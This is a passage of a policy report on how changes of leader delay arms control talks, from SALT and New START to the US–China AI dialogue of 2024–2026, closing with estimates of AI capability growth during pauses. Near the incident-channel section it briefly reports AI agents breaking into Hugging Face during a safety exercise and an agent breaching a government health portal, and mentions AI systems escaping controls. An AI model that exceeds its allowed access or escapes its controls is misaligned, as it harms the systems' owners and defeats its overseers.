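| Hawk (*g* = 0.9) | 1.39 | 1.44 | 1.35 |
| Dove (*g* = 0.4) | 1.09 | 1.14 | 1.10 |

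The hawk is worse off signing a treaty if the rival cheats, so he will sign only if he expects the rival to comply. Most senators know less about the rival than he does, but they can infer from his signature that he expects compliance. The dove is slightly better off signing even if the rival cheats, because he wanted to cut military spending anyway. The senators therefore can't infer from his signature whether the treaty is safe.

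The dove can solve this problem by winning over a senator who specialises in defence, has seen the intelligence and is more hawkish than most colleagues. Such a senator can ask for something in return, usually more spending on forces that the treaty does not limit. The endorsement is still informative even when everyone knows about the deal, because a hawkish senator would demand more to support an unsafe treaty than a safe one, and the other senators can see what the president gave. Kreps and colleagues call the dove's extra concessions the *ratification premium*.

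They tested the idea on two pairs of treaties, each with one treaty under a Republican president and one under a Democrat. For SALT I, Nixon agreed to invest in the Trident submarine and the B-1 bomber after the Joint Chiefs and his defence secretary demanded modernisation. Kissinger later said these were steps the administration was "determined to do anyway".

To seek Senate support for SALT II, Carter had to accept more defence spending than he wanted. In August 1979 Sam Nunn, a Democratic senator whom colleagues trusted on military matters, and two other senators asked for real increases in the defence budget of at least 4 to 5 per cent. Carter had requested 3 per cent. On 12 December he announced an increase of about 4 per cent, and within two weeks the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan.

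Kreps and colleagues believe Carter came close to success. They cite the political scientist Dan Caldwell's conclusion that the Senate would have approved the treaty had it voted in the middle or at the end of August. Polls showed public support already falling by then, but senators were following Nunn more than the polls, and he was reportedly leaning towards approval as late as December.

The next election was already making Senate support for the treaty harder to win. The White House had also courted Howard Baker, the Senate Republican leader, who wanted to be president. In May 1979 two of Carter's aides wrote that Baker's eyes were "firmly on 1980", and he came out against the treaty in June, more than sixteen months before the election.

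The theory has some gaps. By the article's measure of ideology, Nunn was slightly to the left of the senator whose vote would have been decisive, so he was not quite the hawkish endorser the model calls for. SALT II was also a broader treaty than SALT I, and the Senate considered it when relations with Moscow were worse. The model can't distinguish a senator who honestly distrusts a treaty from one who wants to deny the other party a victory. It also treats the foreign government as passive, though a president may use a hawkish Senate to demand better terms from that government.

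### An election-year treaty and a fast one

Nixon and Brezhnev signed the SALT I agreements on 26 May 1972, 165 days before the American election. Nixon wanted an overwhelming vote in the Senate so that he would look like a skilful statesman. Democrats controlled both houses of Congress and had fought him over money for the Vietnam War, but by January his administration had heard that no more than twenty senators would oppose an agreement.

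The hawks worried Nixon more. A week before the signing, Kissinger met senators including Henry Jackson and John Stennis, and Nixon told him that, until the two of them returned from Moscow, talking to the hawks was the priority. During the summit, Kissinger's deputy, Alexander Haig, warned that Nixon would have real difficulty with the right wing of his own party, but added that "they have nowhere else to go".

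The Senate approved the ABM Treaty and the accompanying limits on offensive missiles, each by 88 votes to 2, and the House approved the limits by 329 to 7. Jackson settled for a promise of better terms in the next treaty. In 1976, by contrast, Republican hawks could support Reagan, who was running against Ford. Whether a president hurries or holds back on a treaty therefore depends partly on whether its opponents have a candidate who can win, and not only on whether an election is near.

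SALT I was signed in an election year, so election years do not always stop arms control. But we can't conclude that the election sped up the agreement. The two governments had agreed on an approach a year before the summit, and a president with no election to face might have signed earlier or later.

New START is a different kind of counterexample. Obama, a Democrat, took over from a Republican on 20 January 2009 and signed the treaty 443 days later, on 8 April 2010. Nixon took 301 days just to begin SALT. If Miller's rule of a lost year had held, Obama would have had less than three months to negotiate.

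Obama had advantages that Nixon lacked. START I's inspection system was due to expire in December 2009, so postponing the talks clearly risked leaving the two sides without inspections. The new treaty, New START, was also modest. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, compared with the 1,700 to 2,200 allowed by SORT, the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty that George W. Bush had signed in 2002. But New START counted each bomber as one warhead, regardless of how many it could carry, so by some counts SORT made deeper cuts.

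Even with the deadline, Obama was four months late, and the inspections lapsed. A deadline seems to have worked again in 2021, when Joe Biden extended New START two weeks after taking office and two days before it was due to expire. Both cases suggest a new president can move quickly when he wants to keep an existing agreement and it has an expiry date. Reagan faced no such date with SALT II, and he did not want to keep it.

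The election of November 2010 affected the Senate's vote on New START more than it affected the negotiation. Democrats held 57 seats, and Obama needed at least nine Republicans. When he submitted the treaty in May, he offered $80 billion to modernise the nuclear arsenal. Resistance in the hearings led John Kerry, chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, to postpone the vote until later in the year. Republicans made large gains in the election, and Obama raised the offer to about $85 billion over ten years. Jon Kyl, the Republican whom Obama's officials had contacted at least thirty times, still refused. Obama then turned to another Republican senator, Bob Corker, and to former Republican secretaries of state. The treaty passed by 71 votes to 26 on 22 December, before the newly elected senators took their seats.

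*Electoral Politics, Party Polarization, and Arms Control*, which uses historical evidence and estimates of senators' ideological positions, argues that delaying the vote until after the election helped by making it politically safe enough for a few moderate Republicans to support the treaty. Kreps and colleagues stress that the Republican gains meant the administration had to concede more to win approval. Both accounts are plausible. Some senators could vote more freely once the campaign was over, and the administration had a strong reason to finish before January.

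Obama paid the premium in money and lost hardly any time. The Senate approved New START about eight and a half months after he signed it, while SORT, which passed 95 to 0, had taken more than nine months. The president's party may therefore greatly affect what a treaty costs but have little effect on how long the Senate takes to approve it.

These two treaties disprove a rule that allows no exceptions, but they don't show how often an election helps or how much faster Obama would have moved if he had belonged to Bush's party. To estimate either, researchers would need many more treaties with similar terms and deadlines, and there have been only a few.

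### Old supporters and new ones

Studies that compare many countries have more cases to work with. Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009), in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, examined bilateral military alliances between 1919 and 2001. They distinguished new leaders who depended on the same groups in society as their predecessors from those who depended on different groups. A new leader with different supporters made a government more likely to abandon an alliance before its agreed end in non-democracies, but made no difference in democracies.

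*Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change* (Leeds and Mattes, 2022) extended the comparison to economic sanctions, trade and votes in the United Nations General Assembly. The pattern held for sanctions and votes, but in trade, democracies also tended to change course under leaders with new supporters. *Leadership Turnover and Foreign Policy Change* (Mattes, Leeds and Carroll, 2015) had already made the same argument about United Nations votes.

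In *Why U.S. Foreign Policy Is More Consistent Than Is Generally Assumed* (2023), an interview about the later study, Mattes gives two reasons why foreign policy is stable in democracies. Their leaders need so many supporters that two successive leaders usually share some, even if they come from different parties. Legislatures, courts and permanent officials can also obstruct a leader who wants to change policy.

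The distinction between old and new supporters fits the American record fairly well, if party is a rough guide to a president's supporters. The three changes of party between 1969 and 1989 delayed the talks by an average of 165 to 357 days, while the two changes within a party delayed them by an average of 62 days. But even if the two same-party changes had clearly caused the two shortest delays, chance alone would produce that result one time in ten.

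These delays are consistent with the finding that democracies keep their commitments, because keeping a treaty is different from continuing a negotiation. Carter and Reagan both left the ABM Treaty in force, and Reagan informally observed SALT II for years even though he had campaigned against it. But they set aside their predecessors' bargaining, which no treaty obliged them to continue. The delays of 1977 and 1981 would therefore not appear in a study of broken alliances.

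The theory, which is based on a leader's supporters, fits the Soviet successions less well. Andropov and Chernenko rose through the same party as Brezhnev and kept most of his policy, as the theory suggests they would. But Gorbachev also rose through that party, and he gave up the SS-20s, which the theory would have had trouble predicting.

Trade disputes show a similar difference between autocracies and democracies. Rosendorff and Smith (2015) found that a change of leader in an autocracy greatly raised the risk of a dispute at the World Trade Organization, while a change in a democracy did not and may have lowered it.

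A change of leader can also restore cooperation. In McGillivray and Smith's model in *The Impact of Leadership Turnover and Domestic Institutions on International Cooperation*, foreign governments punish a leader who breaks an agreement by refusing to cooperate while he remains in office. They can resume cooperation with his successor, so voters may have a reason to remove him if doing so is easy enough. Andropov's view that no agreement was possible while Reagan was in the White House resembles this kind of refusal, although Reagan had not broken a treaty.

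New leaders face a further difficulty, which the political scientist Scott Wolford called the "turnover trap". A rival does not yet know how firm a new leader is and so has a reason to test him, while the leader has a reason to exaggerate his firmness. A Binghamton University account of research on the idea cites the 2017 exchanges between Donald Trump and Kim Jong Un as an example of both. The theory is about conflict, so it does not predict how long talks will pause, but it offers a reason why even a well-prepared new government may have a bad first few months.

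Mattes warns that American policy may become less stable. If voters move far enough apart, presidents from different parties may share few supporters, and some may want to undo whatever the other party did. The history of arms treaties partly supports her concern. SALT II and the Comprehensive Test Ban both failed in the Senate under Democratic presidents, and only 7 per cent of Republican senators voted for the test ban in 1999. Republican presidents have since withdrawn from treaties already in force. George W. Bush left the ABM Treaty, and Trump left both the INF Treaty and the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed observation flights. Trump gave Russian violations as a reason for leaving the INF Treaty. Obama's government had made the same accusation but stayed in the treaty.

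## US–China AI talks across the change from Biden to Trump, 2024–2026

The US presidency changed parties again on 20 January 2025, eight months after the United States and China opened their first official talks on artificial intelligence. Joe Biden's government held one round, and Donald Trump's took about twenty months to hold its first. Xi Jinping led China throughout, so any delay caused by a change of leader came from the American side.

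### Geneva and Lima

Biden and Xi agreed to the talks when they met in California in November 2023, and the two delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side.

The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, relying on Chinese state radio, reported that the two sides discussed AI's risks, its global governance and ways to support its development. The Chinese said they were ready to work with the United States and other countries on global standards. They also objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry, the most important being export controls on advanced chips. The Americans complained about the misuse of AI, including by China. The two delegations issued no joint statement and set no date for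 another meeting.

Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, visited Beijing in August. The Chinese foreign ministry said afterwards that a second round would take place at an appropriate time, but Biden left office without one.

Biden and Xi went a little further when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024, eleven days after Trump won the election. They affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was short and included no way to verify compliance. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from the newsletter aisafetychina, credits the Geneva dialogue with producing a later agreement, presumably this one. The Geneva dialogue may have helped, but the two meetings were six months apart, and American officials had other occasions to press for the agreement.

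The Lima statement shows that Xi was willing to agree to something on AI with a president who had 65 days left in office. In 1968 the Soviets were also ready to deal with an outgoing president, but Nixon objected and no summit took place.

### Washington changes course on AI

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, Biden's main order on AI, on his first day in office. Biden had signed it in October 2023, and it required companies developing the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. Three days later, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which directed officials to undo any measures taken under Biden's order that stood in the way of American dominance in AI and gave them 180 days to write an action plan.

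In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told an international AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. China signed the summit's declaration, but the United States refused. Britain also refused, so a government could have had reasons unrelated to Trump for not signing.

The Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June, but the centre went on testing companies' models for dangerous capabilities under voluntary agreements. Under the action plan, released on 23 July, officials were to counter Chinese influence in the international bodies that set rules for AI.

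These decisions removed or renamed much of what Biden's officials had based their AI diplomacy on. They also showed that the new government did not prioritize international agreements on AI safety, though none of them forbade talks with China.

Unofficial contacts continued. In October 2025 American and Chinese specialists met for a regular dialogue on the digital economy, a year after their previous round. They discussed AI and semiconductors and considered proposals for more communication between the two governments, according to the meeting's consensus agreement, published by the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2026). Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution, a Washington research group, have had a joint project since October 2019, according to the Center for International Security and Strategy's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence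 in China and the U.S* (2026). Participants in such meetings can stay informed about each other's views, much as SALT veterans did before START, but they cannot commit their governments to anything.

### The summits of May and September 2026

Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, after a year dominated by a trade war. Trump went to Beijing on 13–15 May 2026, the first visit by an American president in nine years, according to Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026).

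On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, announced that the two leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments on AI, according to the Chinese government's website, gov.cn. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, listed future talks on "AI protocols" among the visit's three most important achievements, aisafetychina reported. The other two concerned trade and investment, which the White House's fact sheet on the visit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), also emphasized. Specialists writing in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were unsure how promising the new channels were.

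In July, Quartz (2026) cited a Reuters report that the talks would take place in September, with Bessent leading the American delegation. The two governments had still not settled the dates, participants or agenda.

The two governments apparently held the talks in September, as planned. On September 24, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the introduction to the Fortune article *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the two countries had "just held their first AI dialogue". It was the first under Trump, as the Geneva talks had taken place under Biden. The next day, the White House referred to the "next exchange", which also implies an earlier one. Neither source establishes who took part or how long the talks lasted.

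The two governments then described the same agreement in slightly different words, both quoted in the news report *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Both said the dialogue's purpose was to exchange views on risks and benefits. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese "in November 2026". Both also announced an incident channel through which each government could warn the other of dangerous events involving AI.

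The White House claimed that the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". Asked about this, a Chinese spokesman said only that his government respected the Americans' wording, according to *واشنطن وبكين تتعاونان لمعالجة الحوادث المتعلقة بالذكاء الاصطناعي*, a report in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. This politely avoided adopting the term. The difference matters little as long as both governments mean the same technology, but many researchers reserve the word for systems far beyond human ability, so it could cause confusion in a text about what counts as an incident.

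The leaders disagreed more seriously about whether to restrain the technology. Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* quotes Trump as writing before the summit that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is", and that China did too. Xi called for both countries to keep AI under human control. Afterwards Trump told reporters that the Chinese wanted to halt American progress because the United States was so far ahead, and that he and Xi had not spent much time on the subject. He had just approved a new dialogue and a warning line, but these conflict with his position less than they seem to, because neither requires an American company to slow down.

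### What happened in November

In a speech to the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York on 10 November, Bessent set out what he expected from the dialogue. "We have begun that important work by establishing a new dialogue," he said, as quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He wanted the two governments to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them. He also confirmed the plan for a direct line on serious incidents. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a news report on the speech, he said Trump and Xi would advance the dialogue when they met in Shenzhen the following week.

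A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi calls on both countries to communicate and coordinate more closely against its safety risks and to make sure that AI always remains under human control.

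Trump's officials claimed more. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks included this. A Czech report, Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, adds that the Chinese account did not mention limits on military systems. Bessent also did not explain how much human involvement would be enough, such as whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole.

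The same day, Trump announced that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) treats this as a significant change, because Trump had insisted that regulation would hold back American companies and help China. He did not say what the guardrails would be or when the two governments would negotiate them. VOA reports that he had said of AI at the APEC summit that "we have to be careful", but it also quotes him declaring that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", so he may have meant very little by joint guardrails.

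It is unclear whether the working-level talks promised for November took place. Neither Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting nor KJZZ's report of Trump's briefing mentions a session of the AI dialogue, but the lack of an announcement is weak evidence either way. The Board of Trade, which Trump and Xi had established in May, first met by video on 13 November, and the Chinese commerce ministry did not disclose the meeting until the 19th, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. AI officials could also have met without announcing it at the time. If they did not meet, the leaders' conversation may have had to replace the promised talks, and it cannot have covered testing methods in any depth.

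Trump's party lost seats in the American midterm elections early that month, but he still met Xi about two weeks later. Wu Xinbo, a specialist on the United States at Fudan University, told the state-owned Global Times that the result had not altered Trump's basic approach to China (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Pressure at home may have contributed to Trump's new interest in guardrails. KJZZ reports that he had just replaced the White House's cyber director after a growing number of technology outages, and that voters in both parties had shown they opposed unlimited building of data centres. But the opposition to data centres gave him little reason to negotiate with China, because it is mostly about noise and pollution.

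### A new dialogue with some of the old subjects

Trump's government gave its AI talks with China a new name, put a different department in charge and described them as new, though it could have called a second round of the Geneva talks instead.

| | Geneva, 2024 | The dialogue of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed by | Biden and Xi, California, November 2023 | Trump and Xi, Beijing, May 2026 |
| American lead | National Security Council and State Department | Treasury |
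| American name | Talks on AI risk and safety | Super Intelligence Dialogue |
| Subjects | Technical risks, global governance, support for development | Risks and benefits, testing before release, human control, incidents |
| Next meeting | "At an appropriate time" | November 2026 |
| Practical result | None from the session itself | Agreement to create an incident channel |

The move to the Treasury is the clearest break. Bessent also handled the trade negotiations with China, so the talks gained a cabinet member with direct access to both leaders' economic bargaining. His role may help the talks survive a technical dispute, but it may also expose them to disputes over tariffs and chips, which a more specialised delegation could have left to others.

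Little of the text from the Biden years carried over. The September announcement refers to the dialogue's establishment and does not mention Geneva. The Lima statement on nuclear weapons is the only agreed language on AI and weapons from the Biden years. Bessent's claim about military decisions is much broader, though it would have been a natural extension of that commitment. But the Lima statement appeared in both governments' accounts of the meeting, while the broader version rests on Bessent's word alone. The two countries therefore had less documented agreement on military AI in November 2026 than in November 2024.

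The two sides' aims changed less. The Chinese had talked in Geneva about governing AI through common standards, and in Shenzhen they were still asking for coordination on its risks. The Geneva process, as a set of meetings with an agenda and people responsible for it, had lapsed, and Trump replaced it. Some observers nevertheless saw the new dialogue as a resumption, and they were right about the general subject. The title of the Fudan analysis refers to "reopening dialogue", and aisafetychina expected the May agreement to end a two-year freeze.

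The incident channel is the most useful addition, although in November the two governments still had much of the work to do. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each country would first need a system requiring its large AI companies to report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree how serious an incident must be before one warns the other, and find technical staff for the job. He thought an AI agent that breaks into computer systems in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

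These definitions are difficult because companies and governments will not want to reveal much. Warning a rival that an AI system has escaped its controls also reveals something about what that system can do. Triolo thought the channel could be useful in tense periods but would last only if both sides trusted it to protect sensitive information.

AI security incidents in 2026, as well as the change of president, help explain the improvement over Geneva. In July nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Officials in Geneva in 2024 could discuss such events only as possibilities, but by September 2026 any American government would have had reason to want a warning line.

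### Why no second round followed Geneva

Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander (2026) write in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that the Geneva talks "stalled" and connect this with the mix of political and technical people in the delegations at that first meeting. They recommend that both countries send senior officials together with real technical experts. China chose a diplomat responsible for relations with North America to lead its delegation, which suggests that it saw the meeting mainly as part of those relations. This would have frustrated Americans who wanted to compare methods of testing models.

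The two sides also wanted different things. China raised global governance and the American restrictions, while the United States wanted to talk about risk and misuse. A second round would have appealed more to Beijing if the United States had offered to ease its chip controls, which Biden did not intend to do. He tightened them again in December 2024 and in January 2025, the week before he left office.

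But export controls alone can't explain this. Biden tightened them in October 2023, and Xi still agreed to the Geneva talks a month later. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. Two Chinese ministries objected, but Xi met Trump three days later as planned. MacCarthy and Schonander advise both governments to keep export controls out of the AI talks, and the events of 2026 suggest this is possible, at least while the leaders want to get along.

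There is less evidence that the coming election discouraged a second round of talks. Beijing had reason to wait for the result, particularly after Biden withdrew from the race in July 2024. The foreign ministry's open-ended promise in August could reflect waiting, but it could equally reflect disappointment over Geneva. If Xi had been determined to save his concessions for the next president, he would have had no reason to agree to the Lima statement with Biden.

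The causes are easier to see after January 2025. Trump's government was dismantling its predecessor's AI policy, and by April the two countries had imposed tariffs of more than 100 per cent on each other's goods. The leaders also made every important decision about the AI talks, so the talks depended heavily on their meetings. Trump and Xi did not meet until Busan, 348 days after the Lima meeting, and AI talks had to wait until the Beijing meeting another 197 days later. A new president's trade dispute with his counterpart can therefore delay AI talks even if he never decides to delay them.

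Because the talks depend on the leaders, they progress quickly when the two are on good terms. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Nixon also relied on personal dealings with the Soviet leaders, but he had a delegation that met regularly, and Ford inherited it. The AI dialogue of 2026 had no comparable institution.

### The three counts

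The period without talks divides as follows. The end date is the date of the Fortune report, so the September session may have taken place a little earlier.

| Period | Days | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 14 May 2024 – 20 January 2025 | 251 | No second round under Biden; Lima statement |
| 20 January 2025 – 15 May 2026 | 480 | AI policy reversed; trade war and truce |
| 15 May – 24 September 2026 | 132 | Preparations for the September talks |
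| Whole gap | 863 | |

The gap between sessions was therefore about 28 months. Counted from Trump's inauguration, as in the arms control cases, it was 612 days, longer than the 525 days Reagan took to open START. The September exchange might not count as a session, since so little is known about it. In that case, the talks had still not resumed when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, 668 days into Trump's term.

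The review time is 480 days if the review ended with the agreement in Beijing, but Trump's government did not spend all that time studying the question. It finished its formal work on AI policy after 184 days, with the action plan of July 2025, and talks with China did not follow for more than a year. As in Reagan's first year, the wait was due more to unwillingness to talk than to study.

How much delay the change of president caused depends on whether another Democratic government would have revived the Geneva talks. Kamala Harris, Biden's vice president and the Democratic candidate in 2024, would probably have kept many of the officials who had arranged them. The first session took place 181 days after Biden and Xi agreed to it in California. If preparations for a second round had begun when the two met in Lima and had taken as long, the round would have been held around 16 May 2025. The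 next talks took place in September 2026, so on that assumption the change of president delayed them by 496 days, or about 16 months.

The change of president may also have caused no delay. Biden failed to hold a second round in the eight months he had left after Geneva, and a Harris government would have faced the same Chinese objections to chip controls. It might have had no more success before 2026, when AI systems had become much more capable and both leaders had more reason to talk about them. The change of president cannot explain the first eight of the 24 months between Geneva and the agreement in Beijing, although the approaching election may have contributed to the delay in those months.

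The change from Biden to Trump more likely than not delayed the talks. Harris would have had no reason to scrap Biden's AI policy or start a trade war on the scale of Trump's, and China had said publicly that it expected another round of talks. But the talks had already stalled and might well have stayed stalled under Harris into the summer or autumn of 2025, so the change probably caused less than the full 16 months of delay.

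## What future elections and successions could cost AI diplomacy

The US Constitution bars Trump from a third term, so the United States will have a new president by 20 January 2029, 793 days after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. If that president took as long to hold a first session as Bush did in 1989, the AI talks would resume on 19 June 2029. They would resume on 17 November 2029 if the delay matched Nixon's, and in September 2030 if it matched Trump's. These dates only apply past delays to the next president, who may be more or less interested in the talks than Bush, Nixon or Trump.

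### The calendar to 2029

| Date | Event | What could change |
|---|---|---|
| 3 November 2026 | US midterm elections | Democrats won both houses of Congress |
| 10 January 2027 | The US–China trade truce runs out | New tariffs could sour relations again |
| Late 2027 | 21st congress of the Chinese Communist Party | Senior officials, and perhaps a named heir to Xi |
| 7 November 2028 | US presidential election | The next president's identity and party |
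| 20 January 2029 | Inauguration | The president and most senior American officials |

The new Congress can't easily stop the AI dialogue, because Trump doesn't need its approval to hold talks. But he would need 67 Senate votes for a treaty. On 4 November Democrats and their allies had 54 seats and Republicans 44, with two races undecided, according to The Indian Express' *US midterm election results 2026* (2026). Even with every Republican behind him, Trump would have to win over at least 21 senators from the other side.

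Congress can also weaken the president himself. Democratic leaders plan investigations of senior officials and have not ruled out impeachment, according to AP's *Democrats win the US House and Senate*. In 1974 Watergate left Nixon too weak to move SALT II forward. Trump might instead look for successes abroad, where Congress has less power to obstruct him. The consultant George Chen told The Straits Times that a deal with China on farm exports could help Trump after his party's losses in agricultural states. No group of voters would so obviously welcome an agreement on AI incidents. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) count the shifting politics in Washington among the threats to the current détente, along with new chip restrictions and an unfinished tariff deal.

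From early 2028, the US presidential campaign will give Beijing reasons both to hurry and to wait. Xi may want to settle what he can with a president who likes dealing with him, as the Soviets wanted to with Johnson in November 1968. But he may doubt that a departing president's promises will last, and candidates of both parties may find it useful to attack whatever Trump has agreed to.

### The Soviet party congress of 1971

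A Communist Party congress can slow a negotiation even if the leader stays in power. In the winter of 1971, Kissinger and Dobrynin were privately negotiating the basic terms of SALT I. By 10 February, Dobrynin had confirmed that the Politburo accepted in principle a deal covering both ABMs and offensive missiles. Later that month, Kissinger gave him a draft letter from Nixon to Kosygin. According to the Office of the Historian's record of the conversation, Dobrynin promised an early answer and thought they could finish before 15 March.

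The answer didn't come. Garrity and Mahan recount that Kissinger, citing Dobrynin, told Nixon that the Soviet leaders were preoccupied with their 24th party congress, which ran from 30 March to 9 April. Dobrynin had to attend too. In the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Department of State to the White House*, Rogers describes meeting him on 26 March, the day before he left. The Soviets accepted the American terms in late April, about six weeks after Dobrynin's target, and the two governments announced the breakthrough on 20 May.

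The congress probably caused only part of this delay. The Soviets still preferred an agreement on ABMs alone, and Dobrynin had already objected to Kissinger's proposed date for halting construction of new missile launchers. Settling these points would have taken time even without the congress. Dobrynin may also have used the congress as an excuse. The formal delegations met in Vienna from 15 March, so the congress delayed a decision but did not cause a gap in the talks.

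Nixon and Kissinger expected the Soviet Communist Party's 24th Congress in 1971 to decide who would run the Soviet Union and how it would approach arms control. Brezhnev emerged as the leading figure and took a conciliatory tone towards the West. *Some Foreign Policy Aspects of the CPSU 24th Party Congress* (Wolfe, 1971) found no major change in foreign policy. After the wait, Nixon was dealing with a Soviet leader who had more authority to sign the agreements the following year.

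A congress can also serve as a deadline. In January 1976 an American reporter pointed out to Brezhnev that the next Soviet congress and the New Hampshire primary were both due on 24 February. According to the Ford Library transcript, Brezhnev replied that he would talk about a SALT agreement in his speech to the congress if the two sides had reached one by then, but they did not reach one in time.

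The 2027 Chinese party congress might therefore distract senior officials from the AI talks for some weeks. Xi met Biden in Bali in November 2022, only 23 days after the last congress closed. Personnel changes at lower levels could matter more. Wu, in *How Will the Next Generation of Chinese Leaders Reconcile Effective Governance*, expects a reshuffle of provincial officials in 2026–2027 and a reorganisation of the national leadership in 2027–2028. The Chinese officials who know the AI talks could move to other jobs about a year before their American counterparts leave office.

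### Xi's succession

Xi turned 73 in June 2026 and has not named a successor, as Al Majalla's *Xi Jinping and China’s deferred succession question* notes. Most specialists expect him to stay. Wu (2025), in *The Dictator’s Dilemma toward the 21st Party Congress*, thinks the congress will give him a fourth term, because he effectively abolished term limits in 2022 and nobody seems able to challenge him. Czin (2025), in *Plotting the Course to Xi’s Fourth Term*, thinks the question for 2027 is more likely to be whether Xi identifies an heir than whether he stays. Many analysts doubt that he will identify one before his new term begins, according to Deccan Herald's *In China, a forbidden question looms*.

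Rumours to the contrary persist. Japanese media have reported that Xi is ill and might hand over to Ding Xuexiang, a member of the party's top committee, but The Diplomat (2025) notes that outsiders cannot confirm this. Xi has also removed many senior commanders. According to Shanaz (2026), these purges could mean either that Xi is losing control or that he is strong enough to discard even his confidants before the congress. Jamestown Foundation's *Terminal Authority* examined evidence from the spring and summer of 2025 and found no visible sign that his authority had eroded, although the purges had halved the size of the commission that runs the armed forces. Removing powerful generals fits better with Xi being strong, but a leader who felt threatened might do the same.

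A sudden succession would be more disruptive than a planned one. Asia Society's *Xi Jinping's Succession Dilemma* lists voluntary resignation, a revolt by other leaders, a military coup and sudden illness among the ways Xi could leave office, but says he will probably rule until he dies. An average American man has roughly a 3 per cent chance of dying within a year at 73, Xi's age, and about a 6 per cent chance at 80, Trump's age. Both leaders have better medical care than the average man, so an unplanned change in either country before January 2029 is unlikely, but the risk is too large to ignore. On these crude figures, the risk is higher in the United States, where Vance would take over at once, as Ford did from Nixon.

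Andropov and Chernenko cancelled no nuclear talks when they took over in Moscow, partly because Gromyko, Ustinov and the General Staff remained in place. China might find such continuity harder to achieve. Lowy Institute's *After Xi* describes how Xi sidelined rivals and dismantled the norms by which Chinese leaders had shared power since the 1980s, so there may be no group of senior colleagues who could keep policy steady while they chose a new leader. Yet the Asia Society analysis predicts some continuity however well or badly China is doing when Xi leaves, and Chinese interest in AI safety talks predates Xi's friendship with Trump.

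The wait for a succession can affect policy. Czin expects officials around Xi to begin competing on behalf of their protégés during a fourth term, but predicts relative continuity in policy. If he is right, the congress poses little risk to the AI talks. The risk will grow in later years, especially if ambitious officials start to treat their rivals' support for agreements with Washington as a weakness.

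### What a pause would cost at AI's pace

One way to compare a pause in AI talks with a pause in arms talks is to estimate how much AI systems would improve in the meantime. METR, an American research organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model can complete half the time. A model with a time horizon of one hour succeeds on about half the tasks that take such a person an hour.

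If this horizon doubles every *D* days, then over a pause of *t* days it grows by a factor of

2^(*t* / *D*).

METR put the doubling time since 2019 at 196.5 days. Recent progress has been faster, and *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), by the AI company Anthropic, gives a doubling time of about four months, or 122 days. At that rate, a pause of 301 days covers 2.47 doublings, an increase by a factor of about 5.5.

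| Length of pause | Precedent | Growth if the horizon doubles every four months | Growth if it doubles every 196.5 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 days | Bush's postponement of START, 1989 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 301 days | Nixon's inauguration to the first SALT session, 1969 | 5.5 | 2.9 |
| 460 days | Suspension of START, 1983–1985 | 14 | 5 |
| 612 days | Trump's inauguration to the AI talks of September 2026 | 33 | 9 |

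Suppose that a model succeeds half the time at tasks that take a person 16 hours, or about two working days. After 301 days, its successors would manage tasks of about eleven working days at the faster rate, or six at the slower one. Only the 124 days were clearly delay caused by a change of leader. The other rows show whole gaps, which may include time lost for other reasons.

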